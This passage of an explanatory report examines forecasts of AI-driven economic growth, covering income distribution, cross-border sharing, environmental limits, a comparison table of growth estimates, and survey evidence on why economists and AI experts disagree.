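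The welfare gains are closer together, at 49% for a low-skilled American born in 2020 and 70% for a high-skilled one. However, if the new technology mainly helps highly skilled workers, all low-skilled Americans born before 2060 end up worse off than they would be without it. Wages can therefore rise even with rapid automation, but this depends on which workers are still needed alongside the machines. The model includes human workers in every scenario, so it is of little use for predicting what happens in an economy that needs almost none.

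### Ownership, taxes and work

If machines did nearly all the work, most people would need another source of income. Suppose the average income is $860,000 and 95% of it goes to owners of capital. A public fund that owned half of all capital could then pay everyone about $409,000 a year. If it reinvested 40% of its earnings to keep up with growth, it could pay about $245,000, nearly five times the $50,000 that most people earned in the earlier example. The hard part would be acquiring the shares. A government could buy them early, while they were cheap, or tax companies in shares rather than cash, but either way it would have to act before most voters had seen the gains.

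The choice of tax also matters. Benzell and Ye tested a basic income of $5,000 a year for every American. When a progressive income tax or a consumption tax funded it, the lowest-earning 76% were clearly better off and GDP in 2050 was only 2% to 3% lower. Funding it with a corporate tax in one country alone made every group worse off, because companies moved their capital abroad. They also tested a subsidy to encourage young people on low and middle incomes to save, which helped low-skilled workers born between 1980 and 2009 but reduced GDP by 5% by 2100. These programmes are small compared with what a tenfold rise would require.

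People would also lose work that some of them enjoy. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, by O'Neill and colleagues, compares 417 occupations. By 2013 estimates, the jobs that were easiest to automate tended to be less satisfying and meaningful. By 2023 estimates, which take chatbots into account, this pattern had weakened or even reversed. O'Neill and colleagues prefer guaranteed jobs in fields such as education and mental health support to a basic income, which they worry would leave people without a purpose. But they also point out that many retired people manage well without paid work.

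### Sharing across borders

Russell's worldwide version of the claim would fail if the extra output stayed in a few rich countries. If world output reached the $790 trillion that his goal now requires, but countries with 15% of the population produced half of it, those countries would have to hand over about $277 trillion a year, or 70% of what they produced, to meet the goal worldwide. The United Nations' aid target for rich countries is 0.7% of national income, and most of them miss it.

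Poor countries could avoid depending on gifts on that scale by owning and running their own machines, but Benzell and Ye give a reason to expect this to be difficult. In their simulation, firms in rich countries adopt the new technology first because their workers are expensive. Their investment raises interest rates everywhere, and investors move money out of poorer countries. China doesn't adopt the most advanced technology until 2046, and growth slows in India and Africa. World GDP in 2050 is almost unchanged, even though the US economy is much larger.

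Poor countries would do better if the machines could build more machines, since capital would then become plentiful sooner. They would still need access to the technology. If a few companies held the rights, they could charge licence fees that took most of the gains. Governments could also block exports of the technology for military reasons. A country whose workers had lost their export jobs to foreign robots might have little to sell to pay for it.

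### The environmental condition

Russell's goal also requires the higher living standard to be sustainable. If output rises tenfold, keeping total pollution and resource use constant requires cutting both by 90% per unit of output. Over 25 years, that is a cut of about 9% a year. Halving the totals over the same period would require a cut of about 11% a year.

O'Neill and colleagues doubt that this is possible, because economic activity has been closely tied to energy and material use. They say humanity has already crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries, which are limits on things like climate change and the loss of species. They also expect efficiency gains to lead to more production, which economists call the rebound effect. If AI halved the energy needed to make a car, and cheaper cars led people to buy three times as many, the total energy used to make cars would rise by half.

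They propose abandoning GDP growth as a goal in rich countries and legally capping resource use, including the energy that data centres consume. The economy could still grow under a cap, but only as fast as resource efficiency improved. A superintelligence might help by designing better solar panels or more easily recycled materials. O'Neill and colleagues reply that the world already has the technology to deal with climate change and that the obstacles are political. This is a fair point about past decades, although cheaper clean technology also makes the politics easier.

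They go further and argue that building AI in an economy devoted to endless growth could teach it to pursue growth at humanity's expense. This is much more speculative. Companies don't train their systems to maximise GDP, and an AI could just as well be dangerous if its developers had some other goal.

The case against growth is strongest against the frontier version of the tenfold claim, in which people who already have a lot get ten times more. O'Neill and colleagues also stress that billions of people can't meet their essential needs, and the catch-up version would help them most. Russell's target requires a little less than five times today's world output at purchasing power parity, so an environmental limit that ruled out a tenfold rise in rich countries might still allow Russell's target. But rich countries would have to accept slower growth so that poorer ones could use the remaining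 resources.

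## What growth forecasts assume

Estimates of AI's effect on economic growth range from adding less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to raising growth to 30% a year or more. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2025), lists 14 estimates. In ten of them, AI adds no more than 1.5 points a year, and in two it adds 18 points or more. The differences come mostly from assumptions about how much work AI will take over and how soon.

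Growth is still ordinary. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, credits spending on AI with holding world growth near 3% (Stan, 2026, *IMF says AI investment is keeping global growth near 3%*). Building a data centre counts as output whether or not the AI inside it later makes anyone more productive. The Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both project US growth below 2% a year for the next decade, according to *AI's phony war?* (Faster, Please!).

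### Forecasts and scenarios side by side

Several of the best-known figures for AI and growth are scenarios or passing remarks rather than forecasts of what the author expects to happen. A scenario shows what would follow if certain inputs were right, and its author may think those inputs unlikely.

Cunningham's list is the source for the table's rows on Acemoglu, Goldman Sachs, Epoch AI's GATE model, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), the Penn Wharton Budget Model (a research group at the University of Pennsylvania) and a paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. The three Anthropic rows come from the scenario paper by Korinek and colleagues, the source of the extreme case mentioned earlier. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, by the economists Ben Moll and Imas (2026), quotes the figures from Dario Amodei and from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher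 who wrote *Situational Awareness*.

The last column shows how long output would take to rise tenfold if the growth rate stayed constant. Where an estimate covers only the growth AI would add, the calculation assumes output would grow 2% a year without AI.

| Author | Date | Period | Growth | Main assumption | Status | Years to tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | April 2024 | Ten years | +0.07 points a year | AI takes over 4.6% of tasks | Forecast | 112 |
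| Penn Wharton Budget Model | September 2025 | To 2035 | +0.15 points a year | Firms automate 23% of the tasks AI could do | Forecast | 108 |
| OECD | December 2024 | Ten years | +0.4 to 0.9 points a year | AI cuts the cost of a task by 30% | Scenarios | 81–97 |
| Anthropic, modest | September 2026 | 2030 | 2.4% | AI does 4% of tasks | Scenario | 96 |
| Goldman Sachs | March 2023 | Ten years after wide adoption | +1.5 points a year | AI could replace up to a quarter of current work | Forecast, if adoption is wide | 67 |
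| Moll and Imas | September 2026 | Next 10–15 years | 4–5% | AI advances fast, the economy adjusts slowly | Baseline, not a forecast | 47–59 |
| Anthropic, substantial | September 2026 | 2030 | 5.4% | AI does 12% of tasks | Scenario | 43 |
| Amodei | February 2026 | None given | 10–15% | Very capable AI | Remark about what could happen | 16–24 |
| Anthropic, extreme | September 2026 | 2030 | 15.4% | AI does 30% of tasks | Scenario | 15 |
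| Korinek and Suh | March 2024 | 20 years | 18% | Machines can do every task within 20 years | Scenario | 14 |
| GATE | March 2025 | 2035 | 30% | Investment in AI rises about 50-fold | Model result | 9 |
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | The decade ahead | 30% or more | Superintelligence arrives | Statement of what could happen | 9 or fewer |

According to e15's *Umělá inteligence nastupuje, ale k 15procentnímu růstu má daleko*, Amodei mentioned growth rates of 5%, 10% and 15% together and said there was no scientific way to calculate them.

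The sceptical baseline of 4–5% annual growth would still produce a tenfold rise in about half a century if it lasted. Moll and Imas offer that baseline only for the next 10 to 15 years, and it refers to total output, so income per person would take somewhat longer to rise tenfold. People now in their twenties could still live to see that. Much of the argument about the tenfold claim is therefore about when the rise would happen.

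### The recipe behind the low estimates

Most low estimates come from a short multiplication. If a task accounts for 1% of all spending and AI makes it a quarter cheaper, the economy saves 0.25% of its resources. Economists add up such savings over all tasks, a method that relies on a result called Hulten's theorem. Acemoglu's version has four inputs:

- AI could do 20% of the tasks in the US economy.
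- Firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years.
- It would save 27% of the labour cost of each such task.
- Labour accounts for about 57% of the cost of those tasks.

The result is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0071, so productivity would be 0.71% higher after ten years, or about 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the 27% comes from tasks that are easy to learn. Including harder tasks, where the right decision depends more on context, lowers the total to 0.53%.

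Because the method multiplies its inputs, moderate changes to each can change the total a lot. Doubling the first three raises the total eightfold, to 5.7%. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with their own reading of the evidence and got 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's figure.

The low estimates also share methods and inputs, so they are not fully independent. An IMF study of Europe used the same framework as Acemoglu, with 19.9%, 23% and 27% as inputs, and a European Central Bank study used the framework too. The Penn Wharton estimate takes the 23% from the same source. If that figure is too low, several of the forecasts are too low as well.

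This method cannot produce a tenfold rise, whatever the inputs. Even if AI could do every task, every firm used it and it cut labour costs to nothing, the estimated gain would be 57%. The theorem is accurate for small changes, where the freed workers make little difference to what everyone else does. The method leaves out new products, faster research and the possibility that machines multiply until labour is no longer scarce. It is therefore a sensible way to estimate the effect of a better office tool, but almost useless for superintelligence.

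### Inputs from 2023

Acemoglu published his estimate in 2024, but its inputs describe the AI of 2023 or earlier. The 20% comes from a 2023 study in which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated which tasks language models could speed up. The 23% comes from Maja Svanberg and colleagues' study of software that interprets images, and it depends on what such systems cost at the time. The 27% comes from experiments with early AI assistants.

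AI has become far cheaper since then, with the cost of reaching a given score on Epoch AI's benchmarks falling about 13-fold a year. A calculation of which tasks are worth automating should therefore now give a figure above 23%. It might not be much higher, because firms also have to pay to install the system, check its work and reorganise around it, and those costs have probably fallen much less.

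The saving per task has changed less than one might expect. Korinek and colleagues estimate from field trials and data from leading firms that it was between 26% and 36% in mid-2026. An estimate based on conversations with Anthropic's Claude models is about 80%, but it covers only cases where people chose to use AI.

The range of tasks has also grown. By the measure Korinek and colleagues use, 14% of work in late 2025 was on tasks where people used Claude significantly. The measure gives half weight to tasks where AI only assists and leaves out tasks where it is rarely used. They assume that people use AI for one in ten instances of the tasks counted, which would mean AI was doing or helping with about 1.4% of all work in mid-2026. At that level, the recipe gives a productivity gain of 0.25% to 0.4% so far, which would be very hard to see in national statistics.

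### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues, writing for Anthropic's research institute, built a model in which AI takes over cognitive work (management, professional, sales and office jobs) between 2026 and 2030. A user sets the five inputs in the first five rows below. The savings are the paper's figures converted into the form Acemoglu uses.

| | Acemoglu, ten years | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
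|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those actually done with AI | 23% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving per task | 27% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Rise in productivity | 0.7% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | just under 1% higher | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
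| GDP growth in the final year | – | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | – | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The modest case nearly matches Acemoglu's estimate but arrives in about half the time. The substantial case would already be remarkable, since growth in the fastest year of the 1990s technology boom was 4.7%. When Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about the same inputs, the median answers implied a GDP increase of about 8%, close to the substantial case. But the answers varied widely. About 30% expected AI to save no time on tasks suited to it, while 49% expected it to cut the time at least in half.

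The labour share falls because automation moves the whole payment for a task from workers to owners of capital, even if the task becomes only slightly cheaper. In the extreme case, AI does 30% of the tasks that people did before, and it replaces people outright in 90% of those. So 27% of labour's tasks go to capital, which by itself would lower the labour share from 60% to about 44%. Because human tasks become relatively expensive, people spend a larger share of their money on them, which brings the labour share back up to 45%.

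In the extreme case, total pay is almost the same as it would have been without AI, because workers receive 45% of an economy that is 32% larger (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.6). All of the gain goes to capital, whose income is 81% higher. Living standards would rise for workers outside the cognitive occupations and for people who owned enough capital or received transfers.

The extreme case also needs far more investment than companies are making now. GDP rises by more than twice as much as productivity because the capital stock ends up 56% larger than it would have been without AI. Capital in the model is worth 3.5 years of output, so the extra capital equals about 2.2 years of 2024 output, nearly all of it added in three and a half years. For the United States, that means roughly $18 trillion a year on top of normal investment, compared with about $4 trillion in the substantial case and half a trillion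 in the modest case. Total AI capital spending worldwide is now close to $1 trillion a year.

Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than past saving would supply. They justify this by pointing out that companies can raise money worldwide for computing equipment and build it in a year or two. Some of the money could come from abroad, but $18 trillion a year is about a seventh of world output. Without the extra capital, GDP growth would be closer to the 13% gain in productivity.

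### Research and physical work in the scenarios

Faster research contributes almost nothing by 2030 in this model, although it is central to most stories about superintelligence. The model assumes that research receives the same share of GDP with or without AI, so a 32% larger economy has a 32% larger research budget. Because ideas get harder to find, the larger budget would eventually raise the stock of ideas by only about 10%, by Bloom and colleagues' estimate. Most of that increase takes decades, and by 2030 the stock is 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI.

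The model also leaves out the feedback loop described earlier. Research in the model makes workers more productive, but it does not improve AI or automate more tasks. Anyone who expects AI to improve itself has to adjust the inputs by hand, for example by assuming a larger saving per task. Korinek and colleagues say their research effect is likely a lower bound. Korinek also worked with Davidson on the model in which growth can explode, so the two results differ because of their assumptions and time horizons rather than because they come from rival economists.

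The scenarios also leave out robots. In them, AI can affect only cognitive occupations, which employ 62% of American workers, and this is the main reason the analysis stops in 2030. Under the model's equations, if AI did all cognitive work at no cost and every displaced worker found another job, output would only about double with the present capital stock. If investors kept adding capital until its return fell back to normal, which would take much longer, output would rise about sevenfold. On these assumptions, superintelligence that could do only cognitive work would fall short of a tenfold rise, unless its research found better ways to do physical work.

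### How GATE reaches 30%

GATE, Epoch AI's growth model, connects investment in AI to the rest of the economy. Investment buys compute, and better algorithms let each unit of compute achieve more. Larger AI systems can then do more tasks, which raises output and pays for further investment. Under the model's standard settings, the world economy is growing 30% a year by 2035.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in the GATE model may exceed 20% a year when AI does only 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year when AI does roughly 50% to 70%. Epoch AI's researchers were surprised that growth was so high long before full automation. Cunningham also quotes a lower figure for GATE, 12% growth with 40% of tasks automated, which is about the peak growth rate of the East Asian economies.

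Growth can be this fast because it depends on how quickly tasks move from people to machines, as well as on how many have already moved. By the formula in the discussion of weak links, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, free machine work in 30% of tasks would double output. If this happened over four years, growth would be about 20% a year. Spread over 20 years, the same doubling would add only about 3.6% a year.

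The investment assumption is the least realistic part of GATE. The model has a single planner who knows how much AI will eventually produce and chooses investment to make households as well off as possible over their lifetimes. This planner would have spent about $25 trillion on AI in 2025, roughly a fifth of world output. Real investors, who do not know whether the model is right, spent a small fraction of that.

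Ege Erdil, who led the work on GATE, expects 30% growth in the United States to take more than ten years, and he points to uncertainty about the model itself. Epoch AI offers GATE as a source of qualitative insight, so its 30% figure is best read as evidence that partial automation could matter a great deal, and it is poor evidence about growth in 2035.

### Thinking in levels

Moll, of the London School of Economics, and Imas, who works at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, expect AI to keep improving very quickly, but they consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100. They accept that growth theory doesn't rule out such growth, since an ordinary textbook model produces explosive growth once machines replace labour.

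One suggested approach is to think about levels before growth rates, by asking how much richer everyone will be in 15 years and then working out the annual rate. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years sounds like a great change, but it takes growth of only 4.7% a year. Becoming ten times richer in 15 years takes 16.6% a year, and at that rate people would be a hundred times richer in 30 years.

Growth also has to speed up from its current rate, so it must be faster in later years to make up for the slower early ones. If growth rose steadily from 2% and the economy had to be ten times larger after 15 years, growth would have to reach about 33% in the final year.

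Following the advice can expose careless use of growth rates. Moll and Imas apply it to a remark, endorsed by Musk, in which the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas told people to expect economic doublings in the 2030s. They read this as growth of 100% a year, which would produce a tenfold rise in a little over three years. But Douglas may have meant several doublings over the whole decade, and three doublings in ten years would require growth of 23% a year.

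People's sense of what growth is plausible comes from a lifetime of growth at 2%, so it will tend to favour slow growth whether or not AI changes anything. East Asian economies that grew 10% a year became about four times richer in 15 years, which would have sounded absurd to most people there beforehand. But they were catching up with richer countries, which the richest countries cannot do.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

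Moll and Imas list five assumptions that they say must all hold for double-digit growth. Each has a serious reply.

One assumption is that automation will spread quickly across the whole economy. The history of electricity and the slow pace of change in medicine and construction are reasons to doubt this. But double-digit growth may not require automating the whole economy. In GATE, growth passes 20% with 30% of tasks automated, and Anthropic's extreme case reaches 15% without any new automation of physical work. Both still require very rapid change. In Anthropic's extreme case, the share of work done with AI rises from 1.4% to 30% in three and a half years, and further growth needs robots once no cognitive tasks are left to automate.

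Growth forecasts assume that people will keep spending heavily on what machines make. If people instead spend more and more of their money on everything else, rapid growth in automated goods adds little to GDP, as with Baumol's cost disease. Among these other things, Moll and Imas mention messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and relational goods, which people value partly because another person was involved. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas argued that relational goods would stay scarce because people are scarce.

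Patel doubted that services between people could be a big part of an economy in which machines build factories and do research. The strongest reason for this doubt is that investment in new machines is spending on automated goods. An economy that reinvests half its output therefore spends at least half of it on automated goods, even if households spend all their money on services such as concerts. GDP in such an economy could grow very fast for years while households noticed much less of the growth.

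Growth forecasts assume that people will buy the output and that firms will invest. Households that lose their wages cannot buy much, and firms may not build factories without customers. In the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde's model of automation, growth is either 11.7% or 2.2% a year, depending on how saving responds, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%*. A tenfold rise would take 21 years at the first rate and 106 at the second. In the same model, households that live paycheck to paycheck suffer large losses.

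As in the AI slump discussed earlier, owners of machines could keep investing and a central bank could stimulate spending. That may not be enough if automation arrives too fast for legislatures to agree on transfers to people who lose their wages.

**No AI-driven cyber attacks that destroy economic value.** AI finds security flaws much faster than people repair them, as Project Glasswing showed. The main reason to doubt that attacks would slow growth much is that the losses would have to be very large. To cut growth from 15% to 10% for a year, attacks would have to destroy or prevent about 4% of output, roughly $1.5 trillion in the United States. Holding growth at 10% for a second year would take losses of about 8.5% of output. Theft alone would not cause losses this large, because it mostly moves money from one owner to another. Attacks on power grids or payment systems could, and fear of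 them might also slow growth if firms refused to give AI systems authority to act.

Forecasters disagree about whether AI that automates research would make technology grow explosively, partly because they disagree about bottlenecks. In a model described in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, automating 8% of tasks is enough to double the economy's long-run growth path, and 13% is enough to make growth explosive. The model rules out bottlenecks by assuming that machine tasks can substitute fairly easily for human ones. If they can't, as in the weak-link model of Jones and Tonetti, each additional AI worker adds less as their number grows.

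This last condition may also be unnecessary. Machines that replace workers can produce rapid growth without any new ideas if they are cheap enough and people save enough, as in the earlier example of 30% growth with $43,500 machine workers. Growth also passes 15% in Anthropic's extreme case, with almost no help from research. Moll and Imas are probably wrong that all five assumptions must hold, at least for a few years of double-digit growth. Their doubts about the speed of automation are harder to answer, because every fast-growth scenario depends on rapid automation.

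### A bet on 15% growth

Moll has publicly bet money on his view. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he pays the philosopher William MacAskill $40,000 if US output per person grows at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Otherwise MacAskill pays him $10,000. Three other people made similar bets at the same odds, bringing the total to $60,000 on fast growth and $240,000 against it.

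At odds of four to one, MacAskill breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%. If both bettors care only about the money, he puts the chance above 20% and Moll puts it below. Their estimates could still be very close, such as 22% and 18%. Money may also be worth less to a winner in a world that has suddenly become rich, so someone who expects fast growth has reason to ask for better odds. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or on risks to human survival.

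The rules exclude recoveries from recessions by comparing output per person with its previous peak. If it fell 10% and then rose 16%, it would be only about 4% above the old peak, and MacAskill would not win. Only human beings count toward the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

Anthropic's extreme case would settle the bet in 2030. Its 15.4% growth rate is logarithmic, equal to ordinary growth of about 16.6%, or slightly over 16% per person. Steady growth of 14% a year would never meet the bet's condition, though it would make Americans ten times richer in under 18 years. Moll could therefore win the bet even if living standards were on course to rise tenfold.

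In September 2026, Musk guessed that AI would roughly double US growth in 2027, from 2% to 4%, and perhaps do more, according to The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year*. The IMF expects 2.3%. By early 2028, official figures will show which forecast was closer. Growth of 4% would be high for the United States but far below the average of 26% a year required for his ten-year forecast to come true.

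## Why forecasters disagree

Economists and AI company leaders can look at the same AI systems and expect growth rates that differ tenfold. They may disagree about how capable AI will become, or about what capable AI would do to an economy. Disagreement about capability should fade as people see what new models can do, but disagreement about its economic effects could continue long after superintelligence arrived.

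### A survey of five groups

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tried to separate the two. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the general public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. Most results group the AI company staff and policy researchers as "AI experts".

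Participants gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030.

| Scenario | Software | Research | Robots | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Does half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student | Unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
| Moderate | Does almost all jobs that take five days | Automated labs quickly improve solar cells | Do the dishes as fast as people | 47% |
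| Rapid | Surpasses all freelance engineers | Finishes years of research in months or days | Help in any home or factory | 14% |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, counting a task only if AI can do it as cheaply and reliably as people. They don't specify how widely people would use AI, so participants had to judge that themselves. Participants then forecast US growth for the future they expected and for each scenario. The table gives each group's median.

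| Group | Expected growth, 2025–29 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | Expected growth, 2045–49 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | Years to a tenfold rise at the last rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 67 |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 45 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 59 |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 52 |

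These rates are for total output, not output per person. The economists' 2.5% is higher than most official and private forecasts, which are close to 2%. Even with rapid progress, they expect the US economy in 2050 to be only 25% larger than they would otherwise expect.

Their forecasts for ordinary households are even more modest. With rapid progress, economists expect the median household's income to rise 24% after inflation, from $80,610 in 2023 to $100,000 in 2050. AI experts expect faster growth than economists do but a lower median income, $95,000. Economists also expect Americans to be slightly less satisfied with their lives in the rapid scenario than they are now.

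The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises the survey and lists the reasons economists gave. Many pointed to the decades it took for electricity, cars and personal computers to raise productivity. Others mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none has done so. Most participants with the highest growth forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these obstacles. Some doubted that US GDP would still be a useful measure, for example because nobody knows whether it would include production in space.

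Slow adoption seems to explain much of the economists' caution. In the rapid scenario, they expect generative AI to assist with 24% of US work hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. More than a third of work hours would therefore still be done without AI 20 years after it became able to do most tasks better than people.

Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey. Just two of the famous economists they had hoped to include, such as Nobel laureates, took part. Economists who agree to spend eight hours on a survey about AI may differ from those who don't, though adjusting the sample for experience and region made little difference.

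### Splitting up the disagreement

Each economist gave a best guess and a range for growth, and a probability for the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues pooled these answers into one distribution and divided its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, into four parts. The last column below converts each part's share for 2030 into percentage points of growth by multiplying the square root of the share by the total standard deviation of 1.49 points.

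| Source of the spread in economists' growth forecasts | Share of variance, 2030 | Share of variance, 2050 | Typical size in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 1.3 points |
| Disagreement between economists about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 0.6 points |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 0.3 points |
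| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.1 points |

Most of the spread comes from uncertainty that each economist acknowledges. Of the disagreement between economists about 2030 growth, about 98% is over how AI of a given ability would affect the economy, and about 2% is over how fast AI will improve.

Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion after comparing published forecasts. Karger and colleagues quote him as writing that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thinks forecasters broadly agree about how quickly new technology spreads and how easily AI services can replace human ones, but have very different AI in mind.

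The two findings may both be right, because Cunningham compared economists with people in the AI industry, while the figures above describe disagreement among economists. The method also gives little weight to disagreement about AI progress when forecasters think that progress matters little for growth. The economists' median growth forecast for 2030 is only about one point higher in the rapid scenario than in the other two. A quarter of them gave that scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. That difference of 13 percentage points changes expected growth by about 0.13 points. If they had all thought rapid progress would bring 20% growth, the same difference would have changed expected growth by more than two points.

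Other evidence favours Karger and colleagues. Moll and Imas share the AI industry's confidence about capabilities, but their baseline for growth is only 4–5%. In February 2026, a separate panel of experts thought the rapid scenario more likely than the survey's participants had, but made almost the same economic forecasts.

Some of the apparent disagreement about economics could still be about AI. Participants who chose the same scenario may have imagined different systems, and those who departed from its description mostly assumed better software and worse robots than described. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect. They also dropped between 11% and 21% of economists' answers from each calculation because the ranges and probabilities were inconsistent with each other.

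### How close the rapid scenario comes to superintelligence

The tenfold claim is about AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance software engineer, writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and runs a business as well as a competent chief executive. The scenario requires slightly less management skill than superintelligence does, since a competent chief executive is below the best, but it also requires physical work, which superintelligence doesn't.

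The AI in the rapid scenario is therefore close in ability to superintelligence, and closer still to Russell's general-purpose AI. Someone who expected far more capable AI by 2030 would have had to choose the same scenario, because the survey offered nothing higher. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios may miss the most extreme beliefs in the industry.

But the tenfold claim assumes widespread use, whereas survey participants could assume that regulation or habit would keep capable AI out of most workplaces. The forecasts of work hours suggest that many economists did. The 3.5% is therefore evidence that economists expect slow adoption, rather than an estimate of growth once superintelligence does most work.

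Participants may also not have taken the description literally. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) writes that he worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what the world would be like if computers could do everything people can. He now thinks this might happen, and that things would "go bananas" if it did. The survey may also have encouraged caution by prominently displaying past growth rates, which Karger and colleagues suggest participants may have relied on too heavily.

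### Arguments that changed few minds

Debate has not led the two sides to agree. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes one question from it, the probability that the world economy will grow more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster's initial estimate was 5%, and the median AI expert's was 25%.

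Participants earned rewards for explaining their reasoning clearly and for predicting the other group's answers, which required understanding its best arguments. Even so, the gap between the groups grew from fivefold to tenfold, as the superforecasters lowered their forecast to 2.5% and the AI experts stayed at 25%.

One explanation for the disagreement was that participants had too many questions to study any closely. The institute therefore brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI for two months. Each spent 20 to 80 hours on the other side's arguments and had to summarise them to that side's satisfaction, but their forecasts did not converge either.

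The study of 22 people is only indirect evidence about growth, because its main question was the risk that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put that risk at about 20% and the sceptical group at about 0.1%. The result is still relevant because beliefs about both catastrophe and growth depend on how powerful AI becomes. But people could be less willing to change their minds about human extinction than about GDP.

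### Starting beliefs

According to Asterisk, the arguments on both sides are weak evidence, so people are right not to change their minds much. They rely instead on starting beliefs that come from a lifetime of experience, almost none of it about AI.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how this works:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Evidence with a strength of 2 would raise the superforecasters' original 5% to 9.5%, and the AI experts' 25% to 40%. Both groups would have responded correctly and would still be far apart. A superforecaster would need evidence with a strength of 13 to go from 2.5% to 25%.

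Economic models rarely provide evidence strong enough to settle the disagreement. Asterisk gives the example of a paper by Jones and Tonetti, in which growth explodes under some assumptions and stays ordinary under others. A reader who already expects either result can find support for it there.

Different starting beliefs can't be the whole explanation, though. If only those differed, the same arguments should have moved both groups in the same direction, but the superforecasters halved their estimate and the AI experts didn't change theirs. The groups must also have disagreed about how strong the arguments were, or seen different ones. Some superforecasters may simply have moved towards the estimates of other superforecasters, whom they had reason to trust.

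### Comparisons, deadlines and definitions

A forecaster's starting belief depends on what they compare AI with. Economists in the survey compared it with electricity and computers, which spread slowly and left growth in rich countries near 2% a year. People who expect explosive growth tend to compare it with the shifts from foraging to farming and from farming to industry, after which growth was many times faster. Neither comparison includes a machine that could do nearly all human work, so we can't tell from the past which is better.

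This explains the survey's results for the rapid scenario better than its results for the near future. All the groups saw the same historical data and expected growth of about 2.5% up to 2030. Their forecasts differed mainly for the rapid scenario, which has no precedent.

Published forecasts disagree partly because they cover different periods. Acemoglu's estimate covers ten years, while Davidson asked about growth by 2100. Moll and Imas look 10 to 15 years ahead, so their forecasts don't contradict a prediction of explosive growth in 2090. Forecasts also define AI differently. Many low estimates describe the office software of 2023, while the highest describe machines that can do every task.

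Forecasters disagree even when they use the same deadline and definition. The tournament's two groups answered the same question and ended up with answers that differed by a factor of ten. Two researchers at the same organisation, Epoch AI, differed by a factor of two or three in their estimates of when milestones such as sustained growth above 5% would arrive.

### Incentives and daily experience

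People at AI companies have money at stake, since high expectations attract investors and many employees own shares. An economist may lose more by predicting a growth explosion that doesn't come than by predicting ordinary growth along with everybody else.

Superforecasters offer a rough test of whether financial interest explains the disagreement, because they are known for accuracy and most have no stake in AI companies. Their forecast for 2045–49 in the rapid scenario is 4.0%, between the economists' 3.5% and the AI experts' 5.3%. Even if financial interest explained the whole difference between the superforecasters and the AI experts, it would account for only 1.3 points, far too little to explain forecasts of 30%. Superforecasters are an imperfect standard, though, since they earned the title on questions that mostly closed within about a year.

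A person's forecast can also affect where they work, because people who expect AI to transform the economy have more reason to work on it. In his 2023 paper with Erdil, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at about even. By October 2025, according to Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, he was running Mechanize, a company he co-founded to automate work.

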